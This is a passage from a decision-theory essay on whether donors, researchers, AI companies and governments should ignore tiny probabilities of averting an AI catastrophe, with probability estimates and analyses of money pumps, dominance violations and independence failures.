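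Bostrom's mugger still gets nothing if Pascal already hopes to go to heaven. That hope made a tail discounter pay, but Pascal has it whether or not he pays. Once he subtracts it, his chance of gaining the mugger's reward is again below all three thresholds. Kosonen gives this as a reason to think that the baseline form of Stochastic Discounting captures the motive for discounting better than the absolutist form. People who feel mugged object to letting a tiny chance decide what they do, and this objection has little to do with their other prospects.

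The same goes for losses. Under the absolutist rule, people with $2,000 take a 1% chance of losing $1,000 into account, while people with no money ignore it. Under the baseline rule, both groups ignore it, which is more consistent but not obviously good advice for either group.

A reader's comment on *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* gives an everyday example of the problem. As a child, the reader believed that accidentally breaking an atom would set off a nuclear explosion, and would have tried hard not to move without being able to dismiss the chance as too small. Ignoring unlikely outcomes might not have let the child move, because nuclear explosions are not especially improbable. The child needed to ignore the chance of causing one by moving. The reader makes a more modest claim than Kosonen's rules do, which is that dismissing tiny probabilities is a good rule of thumb because people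 are bad at estimating them. That would justify ignoring a chance invented on the spot by a stranger more readily than one calculated from a budget and a risk estimate.

Intuition doesn't always favour ignoring unlikely effects. Few people see voting as a Pascal's mugging, although one vote almost never decides an election. A reply in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* is that each vote also changes the totals, which slightly affects what politicians do. If that is right, a discounter can still count this small but likely effect while ignoring the chance of deciding the election. AI safety donations also have likely effects, such as paying for some weeks of research. But if the research is valuable only because it might prevent a catastrophe, a discounter who ignores that chance will give the research no value.

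### What counts as doing nothing

The baseline rules give a special role to a "do nothing" option. Greaves and colleagues note that if no such option makes sense, or if it has no moral significance, every preference that relies on it is questionable. They accept the baseline only for the sake of argument.

For a one-off gift, doing nothing means keeping the money. Its meaning is less clear for an organisation with work already under way. Suppose the government from the earlier example has been running the small AI safety programme for years. If the baseline is having no programme, the large programme has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of preventing catastrophe, and the government should consider paying for it. If the baseline is leaving things as they are, expanding the small programme into the large one adds only 0.8 in 10,000 to the chance of preventing catastrophe, and closing the small programme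 subtracts 0.7 in 10,000. The government ignores both effects, so it has reason to close the programme and save the money. The risks and budgets are the same in both cases, so the conclusions differ only because of what counts as doing nothing.

The blog post *Better difference-making views* raises a similar objection to a related view, difference-making risk aversion, which is a preference for less risk in how much good one does oneself. People who judge acts purely by their consequences usually deny that inaction is special, so they need a reason to use it as the baseline for measuring the difference they make. Using an existing plan as the baseline looks like status quo bias. For example, a donor with a recurring payment would have to treat cancelling it as an intervention.

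The post also discusses other baselines, including a random choice among the options, the best or worst option, and each option in turn. Most of these make the ranking of two options depend on which others are available, as Set-Dependent State Discounting does. The post concedes that people nearly always know which option is doing nothing. That seems true of individual donors, but the government could sensibly describe either baseline as doing nothing.

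### Which states belong together

State Discounting also needs a way to decide which possibilities count as one state. Kosonen calls this the State Individuation Problem. It resembles naive discounters' difficulty with extinction by the hour, but here it can lead someone to overlook a large chance of making a difference.

Suppose a head of government can sign a treaty with a 10% chance of preventing an AI catastrophe that would otherwise happen this century. That chance is clearly not negligible, and a table with three columns for the possible states puts all of it in the middle column. But Kosonen asks why the states should be divided into those three columns. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, and treating them all as one state looks arbitrary. Describing the states in more detail avoids this, but with enough detail every state has a negligible probability. The only other non-arbitrary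 method Kosonen finds is to group together states in which each option's outcome has exactly the same value.

Grouping outcomes by their exact value splits the treaty's 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe into many smaller chances. Preventing a catastrophe in 2040 is worth slightly more than preventing one in 2090, because without the treaty people would have had fifty fewer years. If the 10% is spread evenly over the days of a century, and each day gives a slightly different value, then the treaty has about a 1 in 365,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe on any particular day. That is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, so a leader who uses either threshold ignores the chance for each day and concludes that the treaty achieves nothing. Kosonen concludes that grouping by exact value fails to express the No Difference Argument, which was supposed to exclude only small chances of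 making a difference.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that anyone who ignores states whose probability is below a threshold cannot avoid this dependence on description, and objects that such people become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Kosonen's tie-breaker partly answers the second objection, since a donor choosing between two AI safety charities that both count for zero will pick the more effective one. But if the less effective charity also does some trivial good for certain, the donor will pick that one, even if the other is a thousand times better at preventing catastrophe.

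One possible repair is to combine similar states before discounting. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries this with a threshold of one in a million. Suppose a prospect has a 1 in 1.5 million chance of 10 million units of value and the same chance of 9 million. Each chance is below the threshold, but their sum is above it, so combining them seems reasonable. If the second reward were a single unit instead, combining the chances would let an improbable huge reward count only because it was averaged with an improbable tiny one. The essay therefore limits combining to rewards of similar size, for instance within a factor of ten.

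This works for the treaty because, on Kosonen's figures, preventing a catastrophe is worth about 12 trillion lives whichever day it would have happened, so the leader can combine the days and count the full 10%. But the tolerance is another number that somebody has to choose. The essay also concedes that the method fails for a prospect with two million equally likely rewards, each a hundred times larger than the last. No two are close enough to combine, so the discounter ignores them all. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that any procedure for rescuing such cases faces a dilemma, one side of which is that the procedure may bring fanaticism back.

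Baseline Stochastic and Baseline Tail Discounting handle the treaty without any grouping, because they depend on the chance of gaining at least a certain amount. Whichever day the catastrophe would have come, preventing it saves more than 11 trillion lives. The chance of gaining at least that much is 10%, so under the stochastic rule the treaty is worth at least 1.1 trillion lives. The tail rule removes a probability of only 1 in 10,000 from the top of that 10%, so nearly all of it still counts. Neither rule helps the donor with $10,000, whose chance of any large gain is still 1 in 10 billion. The rules also don't settle what counts as doing nothing, and the government with the small programme would still have reason to close it.

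## How likely is a given person, company or government to change whether an AI catastrophe happens?

The donor's table used a 1 in 10 billion chance that a $10,000 gift decides whether a catastrophe happens. Newer inputs raise that figure more than twentyfold, though it stays far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. The chance is much higher for some researchers, and it can be hundreds of thousands of times higher for the largest foundations and governments.

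### A donor's share

The usual estimate of the marginal risk reduction multiplies three numbers:

δ = risk of catastrophe × share of that risk a budget would remove × one's own share of the budget

Kosonen's 2021 inputs give 0.1% × 1% × ($10,000 ÷ $1 billion), or 1 in 10 billion. Since then, survey estimates of the risk have stayed well above 0.1%, and funders now expect to give more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice and leave out what AI companies and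 governments spend on their own safety research.

If the risk of catastrophe is 5% (the survey median) and a $1.85 billion budget removes 1% of that risk, the $10,000 gift has a 1 in 370 million chance of averting a catastrophe. The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Chance that $10,000 averts a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% risk, 1% of it removed, $1.85 billion budget | 1 in 370 million |
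| Risk of 0.38% | 1 in 4.9 billion |
| Risk of 16.2% | 1 in 114 million |
| Budget removes 0.1% of the risk | 1 in 3.7 billion |
| Budget removes 10% of the risk | 1 in 37 million |
| Budget of $570 million, as in 2025 | 1 in 114 million |
| Budget of $6.84 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion |

The 16.2% is the survey mean. The 0.38% is the estimate of people with strong forecasting records who took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It appears in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 forum post by a first-year university student. The largest budget comes from a scenario in *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) in which the OpenAI Foundation and the founders of Anthropic begin giving on a large scale in 2028. The last two rows use the pessimistic assumption that a bigger budget removes no more risk than a smaller one.

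Nobody has measured what share of the risk a given budget removes, so this is the weakest input. But even the probability in the most favourable row is about 1/250 of Condorcet's threshold, and the one in the least favourable row is still about 400,000 times Monton's. A small donor can be very unsure of the inputs and still know which thresholds their chance of making a difference falls below.

### Large funders

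If δ is proportional to the money, it now takes about $370 million to reach Buffon's threshold and $26 million to reach Condorcet's. A few people give that much. Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, and its $1 billion has about a 1 in 3,700 chance of averting a catastrophe. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, which by the same formula has about a 1 in 10,500 chance, just below Buffon's threshold.

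The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly supports work on risks from AI, recommended $63 million in grants in its main round of 2026. According to Manifund, Moskovitz and the investor Jaan Tallinn were to pay for all of it, with Tallinn contributing $34 million. Tallinn's money has a chance of about 1 in 108,000 of changing whether an AI catastrophe happens, which is above Condorcet's threshold. The same formula gives a chance of about 1 in 53,000 for a research organisation that receives $70 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving granted Redwood Research over two years.

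These figures are probably too high, because they treat every dollar as equally useful. Funders usually pay for the most promising projects first, so the last million does less than the average million. There may also be too few good projects. In Chuzeville's scenario, the field can make good use of only $0.92 billion of the $6.84 billion available in 2028.

### One research career

Estimates of a career's impact often use the "microdoom", a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. Buffon's threshold is 100 microdooms and Condorcet's is about seven. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, another forum post, presents three simple models, which all assume that the risk from AI is above 20% and that 350 people work on reducing it.

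The first estimate assumes that expanding the field to 10,000 people would lower the risk by ten percentage points and that each recruit would contribute equally, which gives 10 microdooms per career. The second assumes that the field's effect grows with the logarithm of its size and would reach 20 percentage points at 100,000 people, so one more person averts 49 microdooms. The third assumes that the present workforce lowers the risk by ten percentage points and that a tenth of the people account for nine tenths of the effect. The mean is then 286 microdooms, but the median is only 31, or about 1 in 32,000. Only about the top fifth of researchers exceed Buffon's threshold, but even a researcher at the tenth percentile, with 14 microdooms, exceeds Condorcet's.

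The third model's estimate is generous because it implies that without those 350 people the risk would be ten percentage points higher, which is twice the median survey estimate of the whole risk. The model also divides the field's total effect by the number of people in it, which gives the average effect per person, but someone choosing a career needs to know how much one more person would add. A comment on Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) explains that the two differ because a field of 500 people probably has much more than half as good a chance of averting disaster as a field of 1,000.

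The average person working on AI safety can avert much more risk than the next recruit would, particularly now that the field has grown. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) finds 500 full-time posts in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, growing by about 30% a year. There are also about 600 technical posts. With 1,100 people, the logarithmic model gives an average of 111 microdooms averted per person, but only 16 for the next recruit.

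More sceptical assumptions give much smaller figures. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* considers a graduate who has under four years to work before human-level AI arrives. Allowing for inexperience, that person adds 1.7 researcher-years to a total of about 15,000, or roughly 0.016% of a doubling. If each doubling removes 5% of the risk, the graduate removes about 8 parts in a million of it. With a risk of 0.75%, and counting only 30% of the contribution because somebody else might have done the job nearly as well, δ comes to about 1 in 54 million. (The post's published total implies roughly twice that.)

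The 0.75% figure was a mistake. The student had attributed it to a group of forecasters called Samotsvety, but a member replied that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. That correction alone raises δ to about 1 in 1.6 million. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026, covers a similar range. Its median case is a 50% chance that 2,500 researchers lower the risk by 5 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000 per researcher. Its low case is a 1% chance that 10,000 researchers lower the risk by one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million per researcher. The probability that one person's career makes the difference can therefore be above or below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, depending mostly on how much one thinks the whole field reduces the risk.

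### Companies and governments

The formula fits companies badly, because their influence comes mainly from what they build and release. Unlike donors, a few executives can decide to hold back a model that does badly in safety tests.

How much such a decision changes the risk is hard to estimate, but if the total risk is 5%, changing it by 1 part in 500 is enough to reach Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that five companies each make four major release decisions a year for ten years, and that the whole risk is spread evenly over those 200 decisions. Each decision would then account for a 1 in 4,000 chance of catastrophe. Most releases probably matter much less than that, and a few much more. Holding back a model also achieves little if a rival soon releases something equally dangerous.

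In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that a US programme costing less than $400 billion over a decade would lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. To make the lower figure plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of possible worlds that differ in the things we are uncertain about in our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

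The estimate covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and a catastrophe is any event that kills at least five billion people, even if humanity recovers. Up to $10 billion of the budget goes to AI safety and governance. If the benefit is divided in proportion to spending, the AI part has a 1 in 40,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If it is divided in proportion to the risks Shulman and Thornley use (10% from AI, 3% from pandemics and 5% from nuclear war over a century), the chance is about 1 in 1,800. Only the second figure is above Buffon's threshold. With their better estimate of 0.5 percentage points, both chances are five times higher and exceed the threshold.

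### Helping and harming

Safety work can also make a catastrophe more likely. One commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* argues that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. The commenter also suspects that work on today's models draws researchers away from problems that will matter more for later ones. Funders take this risk seriously. According to Manifund, the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds asked a panel of outside groups in 2026 for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose balance of good and harm was disputed.

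An act's gross chance of changing the outcome is its chance of preventing a catastrophe plus its chance of causing one. Its net chance, δ, is the chance of preventing one minus the chance of causing one. A comment on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives an example in which the gross and net chances are as far apart as possible. A prophet who has never been wrong predicts that a country will explode unless every adult there stamps the correct foot. Nobody knows which foot is correct, and if all the adults stamp the wrong one, the country is destroyed at once. Stamping the left foot is certain to make a difference, but it is as likely to destroy the country as to save it, so δ is zero.

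Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a model in 2023 that compares charitable projects by simulating each of them many times. In many runs a project makes no difference, either because a catastrophe happens despite it or because none was going to happen. In some runs the project prevents extinction, and in others it causes extinction. When the model allowed for a long future, 150,000 runs were too few to show reliably whether a project to reduce existential risk did more good than harm on average. The average became stable only after billions of runs.

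Under the model's default settings, a small AI safety project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect on the risk, and any effect it does have is 70% likely to be good. It therefore has about a 2.5% chance of lowering the risk and a 1.1% chance of raising it. If good and bad effects are equally large, the net effect is 40% of what it would be if every effect were good. This falls to 10% if an effect is only 55% likely to be good, and below 50% δ is negative. Moderate doubt about whether the work helps therefore matters less than doubt about how much risk the field can remove, but someone who thinks good and bad effects are about equally likely has little reason to expect any benefit.

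Difference-making discounters should consider the chances of helping and of harming separately, rather than only comparing δ with the threshold. Suppose a company that pauses development has a 3% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2.999% chance of causing one by letting a more reckless rival take the lead. Its δ is 1 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's threshold, but neither chance is small enough to ignore. For the $10,000 gift, both chances are tiny.

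### Roads, votes and asteroids

People already act on chances as small as some of these. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis suggests that a chance of at least 1 in a million should not be dismissed as Pascal's mugging. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than 1 in a million flights, yet pilots train for engine failure throughout their careers. Lewis estimates that crossing a road once without looking both ways adds about 8 in a million to the risk of serious injury, which Buffon's threshold would allow a pedestrian to ignore.

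The chance that one vote decides an election is roughly *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *k* is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the contest is. With 10 million voters, the chance is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, much higher than the donor's 1 in 370 million. But deciding the election would not by itself avert a catastrophe. If one party would adopt Shulman and Thornley's programme and the other would not, a voter with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, the same as Kosonen's original figure for the gift.

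Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, concludes that it is hard to find a view that undermines work for the long-term future without also undermining seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. AI safety may take a whole career, while looking both ways takes a second and voting takes an hour. This is a good reason to demand more from a career, but a discounting threshold takes no account of time or effort. A comparison that includes them must also include the stakes. A career that averts 10 microdooms saves, in expectation, 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, or one for every hour of a 40-year working life.

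Some people also spend careers on very unlikely dangers. Lewis puts the chance of a collision with a planet-killing asteroid at 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century, and thinks most people are glad that astronomers watch for one. But the astronomers' work is also useful for finding smaller asteroids that could destroy a city.

People also repeat everyday precautions more often than donations. Someone who crosses a road every day for 70 years without looking has, on Lewis's figures, nearly a one in five chance of serious injury. A donor who gives $10,000 every year for 40 years still has only about a 1 in 9 million chance of averting an AI catastrophe. A pedestrian can therefore justify looking by applying Buffon's threshold to a lifetime of crossings instead of a single one, but the donor's chance is below the threshold whether it is counted over one year or all 40.

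The probabilities also rest on different kinds of evidence. In the comments on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, one reader argues that even a 1 in a trillion chance should be taken at face value if it comes from a well-tested model, as it might for asteroids, and that a case is Pascalian when its probability is more or less made up. Another reader says that estimating the effect of a year of AI safety research means multiplying about five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten. Lewis prefers to account for such doubts by lowering the estimate, by several factors of ten if necessary, and then using it like any other probability.

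This adjustment matters most for actors in the middle of the range. Someone who is 99% sure that an estimate is baseless, and assumes the true effect is zero if so, should divide the estimate by 100. The median researcher's 1 in 32,000 becomes 1 in 3.2 million, which is below Condorcet's threshold. The American programme's 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 100,000, which is still above it. The small donor's chance was already below Condorcet's threshold, and would fall below Monton's only if the donor were more than 99.9999% sure that the estimate was baseless.

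## Does ignoring unlikely effects lead to contradictory choices?

A large foundation's or government's chance of averting a catastrophe can be close to Buffon's threshold. Near a threshold, people who ignore unlikely effects of their own acts can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or choose an option that cannot turn out better than its rival and may turn out worse. Decision theorists treat such choices as evidence against a rule, because someone who makes them gets less of whatever they value. The difference-making rules fail more tests of this kind than the outcome-based rules, although neither group passes them all.

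### Preferences that go round in a circle

Kosonen constructs a circle of choices among three ways to spend a donation. The donor ignores any probability below 2%, a threshold that is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | Risk of AI catastrophe | Lives saved now |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 5% | 2 |
| Mixed AI safety | 4% | 1 |
| Pure AI safety | 3% | 0 |

A pairwise discounter compares these options two at a time. The donor prefers Pure AI safety to the nets, because it lowers the risk by two percentage points, which is just enough to count, and a catastrophe would kill far more than two people. The donor prefers the nets to Mixed AI safety, because the risks differ by only one percentage point, which the donor ignores, and the nets save one more life. But the donor also prefers Mixed AI safety to Pure AI safety, because the risks again differ by only one point and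 the mixed option saves one more life.

Whichever option the donor has, they prefer another. If they will pay a little for each switch to an option they prefer, three switches return them to their original option with less money. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

The circle can also arise with a lower threshold and ordinary options. Suppose a foundation has $440 million to spend, and $370 million buys a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, as the formula for donors implied. The whole budget then buys a chance of about 1.2 in 10,000, and half of it buys 0.6 in 10,000. At the 2020 price of bednets, the whole budget would save 110,000 lives and half would save 55,000. With Buffon's threshold, a pairwise discounter prefers spending everything on AI safety to spending everything on nets, everything on nets to an even split, and an even split to everything on AI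 safety. Small donors avoid this because none of their options reaches the threshold, so they prefer nets to AI safety in every comparison.

A set-dependent discounter avoids cyclic choices, but adding an option can still change what they choose, as it did for the government with two AI safety programmes. When all three of Kosonen's options are available, the donor ignores two separate 1% chances of preventing a catastrophe and buys nets. Without Mixed AI safety, the two chances merge into a single 2% chance, which the donor doesn't ignore, so they switch to Pure AI safety.

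This violates Contraction Consistency, the principle that an option that is acceptable when many are available should still be acceptable when some of the others are removed. In practice, someone could get a set-dependent foundation to buy nets just by suggesting a mixed programme that nobody intended to fund.

Baseline rules avoid both problems in this example, because the two percentage points from Pure AI safety count no matter which other options are available. The ranking is Pure AI safety, then nets, then Mixed AI safety.

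That ranking is stable only while "doing nothing" keeps the same meaning. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) describes someone who is sure to receive $1,000,000 and who ignores changes in probability of five percentage points or less. They will pay to swap this for a 95% chance of the million plus a certain $50, because they ignore the five-point loss. The new prospect is what they then get by doing nothing, so they pay again to swap it for a 90% chance plus a certain $100. The original prospect now offers a ten-point higher chance of the million, which they don't ignore, so they pay a third time to get it back.

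An AI company could make the same mistake with the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each system it releases adds half of Buffon's threshold to the risk, and the company compares each release only with the world after the previous one. It would ignore every increase, but after 40 releases it would have added 0.2 percentage points to the risk, 20 times the threshold.

One remedy, proposed in *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, is to keep a running total of the small changes one ignores, and to stop ignoring them once the total is large enough. Barrett's trader would then refuse the second swap, and the company would have to count the risk from its second release.

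The remedy requires deciding which choices belong in the same total. A commenter on the essay asks whether someone who will travel 250 miles by car and 250 by bicycle should wear both a seatbelt and a helmet, or neither, if each risk is below the threshold but their sum is above it. The reply is to group all decisions that might kill the person. The commenter had already objected that this makes the threshold far lower in practice than the one the person chose, since people make many such decisions. An AI company would similarly have to decide whether its lobbying and published research belong in the same total as its releases.

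*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* also argues that a procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore either leads to cyclic preferences or brings fanaticism back.

### Choosing an option that is never better

Kosonen's next example is about space settlement. The Earth will be habitable for another billion years, and two programmes with the same cost might help humanity last longer. The table gives humanity's remaining lifespan, in billions of years, under each of four possible events.

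| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3% | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| Programme 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Programme 1 is at least as good as Programme 2 whatever happens, and three billion years better if the second event happens. This is called statewise dominance, and it is hard to see what could justify choosing Programme 2.

A baseline state discounter nevertheless chooses Programme 2 if their threshold is just above 2% and they group events by the exact size of the gain. Compared with doing nothing, Programme 1 has a 3% chance of adding one billion years and a 2% chance of adding four billion. The discounter removes the 2% chance and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, which makes the programme worth 0.03 ÷ 0.98 billion years, or about 31 million. Programme 2 has a 4% chance of adding one billion years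 and a 1% chance of adding four billion. After the discounter removes the 1% chance and rescales, it is worth 0.04 ÷ 0.99 billion years, or about 40 million.

The discounter prefers Programme 2 *because* it does worse in the second event. Its modest gain there is the same size as its gain in the first event, so the discounter groups the two together. Programme 1's larger gain in the second event belongs to a group that is too improbable to count.

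State discounters could avoid this result by putting every event in which humanity lasts longer into one group, but they would need a reason for that grouping, as they did for treating all AI catastrophes alike. Baseline Stochastic and Baseline Tail Discounting do better because under either rule the programmes tie, and the tie-breaker, undiscounted expected value, selects Programme 1.

### Moving a catastrophe from one state to another

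A different kind of dominance, stochastic dominance, is a problem for all three baseline rules. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. It doesn't matter which states the good and bad results occur in. People who care only about how the world turns out seem to have no reason to choose a dominated option.

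An invented example shows how the baseline rules violate this principle. There are 100 equally likely states, and if nobody acts, an AI catastrophe happens in ten of them. The threshold is 2%. Act A prevents the catastrophe in one of the ten states and changes nothing else. Act B prevents it in all ten but causes it in nine of the other 90. Act B also makes every state slightly worse, by an amount *c*.

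| | Chance of preventing a catastrophe | Chance of causing one | Resulting risk | Cost | Value to a baseline discounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Act A | 1% | 0 | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | 10% | 9% | 9% | *c* | 0.01 × *V* − *c* |

Both acts leave the world with a 9% risk, but B costs something and A is free, so A stochastically dominates B. But the discounter ignores A's only effect, because its probability is 1%. B's chances of helping and of harming are both well above 2%, so the discounter counts both in full and credits B with the one-point reduction that A also achieves.

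The discounter can prefer B to A even when B sacrifices many lives. If *V* is 12 trillion lives, 0.01 × *V* is 120 billion, so the discounter prefers B as long as it sacrifices fewer than 120 billion lives, about 15 times the number of people now alive. (Baseline Tail Discounting gives a slightly higher figure.) In return, B only changes which states are doomed.

The same thing can happen with realistic thresholds. In the earlier example, the company's pause has a 3% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2.999% chance of causing one, a net reduction of 1 in 100,000. If the company could instead fund safety research that costs the same, cannot backfire and lowers the risk by 1 in 20,000, the research would do five times as much good. With Buffon's threshold, however, the company ignores the research and counts the pause. These rules favour drastic acts that might go badly wrong over small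 reductions in risk that cannot backfire, roughly the opposite of what most people want from caution.

A pairwise discounter correctly chooses A over B. The two acts lead to different results in 18 states, but each does better in nine of them, so the differences cancel out and B's cost makes A the better choice. But if A also has a cost, smaller than B's, the discounter's preferences form another circle. It prefers doing nothing to A, A to B, and B to doing nothing.

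Pairwise discounters can also choose stochastically dominated options when the results depend on unrelated events. In another of Kosonen's examples, separate coins decide the two lotteries that misled the naive discounter. The first coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, which pays $10, and a 1% chance of landing on its edge, which pays $100. For the second coin, these chances are 49% and 2%, so it is the better option. With a 3% threshold, the discounter ignores every combination in which either coin lands on its edge. The discounter then picks the first coin because it is slightly more likely to land heads.

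Barrett, who leans towards a difference-making rule, calls its conflict with stochastic dominance the view's "dirty secret". Barrett proposes replacing stochastic dominance with *difference-making dominance*, which applies the same test to the gains and losses an act produces instead of to the resulting state of the world. Barrett does this to keep events that nobody can affect out of the decision.

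Under that principle, neither A nor B dominates, since B has a much higher chance of a large gain and A is certain not to make things worse. The replacement therefore allows B but gives no reason to choose it. B still looks like a mistake to someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe.

### Trouble for outcome-based rules

Tail Discounting and Absolutist Stochastic Discounting avoid the circles and dominance violations above, but they and their baseline versions conflict with a principle called Independence. According to this principle, if one prospect is better than another, it should remain better when each becomes part of a larger lottery that is otherwise the same.

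Kosonen starts with a choice between getting nothing and flipping a fair coin to win $1 or lose $1,000,000. Any sensible person turns down the flip, and so does a discounter. Now suppose there is a 98% chance of winning $1, and the person's choice between the flip and nothing applies only in the remaining 2% of cases. The overall chance of losing $1,000,000 is then 1% if the person chooses the flip.

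A stochastic discounter with a 2% threshold and no other money ignores that loss. The lottery with the flip has a 99% chance of paying $1, so it is worth 99 cents, while the lottery without it is worth 98 cents. The discounter therefore prefers to include the flip, however large the loss. A tail discounter with a 1% threshold makes the same choice.

A trader can exploit this preference. Suppose the discounter already has the lottery with the flip and may decline the flip if they reach it. They know they would decline, because by then the chance of losing a million would be 50%. Keeping the right to decline therefore turns a lottery worth 99 cents to them now into one worth 98 cents, so they would pay the trader half a cent to remove that right. Yet they could have had the same lottery for free by keeping the right and not using it.

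The result is more disturbing when the loss is a catastrophe. Suppose a company follows Baseline Stochastic Discounting with Buffon's threshold and expects to make $10 billion by launching a new AI system. A free test has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw. A system with the flaw has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a system without it is safe. Launching without the test therefore adds 0.75 in 10,000 to the risk of catastrophe, which the company ignores. If the test did find the flaw, the company would cancel the launch, since a 50% chance is far too high to ignore. From the company's present point of view, the test can only reduce its chance of making money, so the company would pay up to about $750,000 to avoid it.

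A company that ignores only unlikely outcomes would reason similarly if it followed Tail Discounting and an AI catastrophe were otherwise almost impossible. But if the risk is already 5%, the company counts the extra 0.75 in 10,000 and wants the test. Violating Independence is a defect in both groups of rules, but at the probabilities most people give to an AI catastrophe, it leads to reckless decisions about that risk mainly under the difference-making rules.

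Discounters of both kinds would also pay a substantial sum for even a tiny increase in the chance of a great good, if it raised that chance from just below the threshold to just above it. Kosonen finds this less worrying than the violation of Independence, because the buyer at least gets something for the money. Monton suggests giving less weight to probabilities just above the threshold, which makes the jump in value at the threshold smaller. Barrett suggests that the threshold is vague, like the number of grains needed to make a heap.

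### Can discounters avoid these choices?

One proposal is to remove all dominated options before applying the discounting rule. Kosonen mentions this in a footnote and thinks it looks ad hoc but may be worth the loss of simplicity. The proposal works in the example with 100 states, because the discounter removes B and the tie-breaker then favours A over doing nothing.

But a dominated option has to be no better in any respect, so even a very small advantage keeps an option from being dominated. If the safety research costs the company one dollar more than the pause, it no longer dominates the pause, and the company prefers the pause again. Filtering can also make decisions depend on which options are available. Suppose A costs a little, but less than B. A discounter who can choose only between B and doing nothing picks B. If A is also available, they remove B because A dominates it, then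 ignore A's 1% chance of helping, and so do nothing.

Another proposal is to make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. The person with the coin-flip lottery could resolve at the start to go through with the flip, and would then have no reason to pay the trader. Kosonen replies that no reasonable plan would require someone to accept a 50% chance of losing a million dollars to win one dollar when they could walk away. The loss could be as large as one likes, and its probability at the moment of choice could be close to 100%. In the company's case, resolute choice would mean launching the system even after the test had found the flaw.

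Defenders of resolute choice can answer that plans are supposed to commit people to acts they would otherwise reject. They can also point out that calling the commitment irrational comes close to assuming what Kosonen wants to prove, that the lottery with the flip was the wrong choice. The first answer is reasonable for many plans, such as keeping a burdensome promise, but it is much less convincing here because carrying out the plan exposes people to an enormous loss and protects only a tiny benefit.

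Discounters could also stop thinking ahead and take whichever option looks best at each step. That protects them from the trader who offers to remove the right to decline, but not from one who uses an example of Barrett's. Two boxes, Risky and Safe, have a 10% chance of both being winners and are otherwise both losers. If they are winners, Risky has an even chance of containing $1,000,000 and is otherwise empty, while Safe contains $1,000. If they are losers, Risky contains $20 and Safe contains $10. Someone who ignores probabilities of 5% or less ignores the million, so they value Risky at $20 and Safe at $109, and will pay to swap Risky for Safe. But once they learn whether the boxes are winners, they prefer Risky either way and will pay to swap back.

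Barrett accepts that discounters face these problems but argues that fanatics face worse ones. He compares two versions of the St. Petersburg game. One pays the usual $2, $4, $8 and so on, and the other, which uses a separate coin, pays a dollar more in each case. A fanatic who has the first game will pay a little to exchange it for the second. Suppose the second game is then played and the prize is $9. Because a fanatic values the first game above any finite sum, they will pay any amount, even a billion dollars, to get it back. A discounter avoids this trap by putting a modest finite value on both games.

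The comparison helps discounters less than it first appears to. The fanatic's loss depends on a game with infinitely many possible prizes and no upper limit, whereas a foundation can make circular choices just by considering an even split of its budget. Someone who maximises expected value among finitely many outcomes never pays for a swap and then pays to reverse it without learning anything new. Barrett acknowledges that people who put an upper limit on value can avoid money pumps, but rejects such limits for other reasons.

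Barrett's argument is also about whether to discount small probabilities at all, so it can't settle which ones to discount. Barrett concedes that Tail Discounting respects stochastic dominance and leads to fewer inconsistencies over time. The case for ignoring unlikely effects therefore has to rest on something other than coherence, and Barrett's main reason is that a decision should not depend on parts of the world it cannot change.

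## Should events nobody can affect bear on which chances to ignore?

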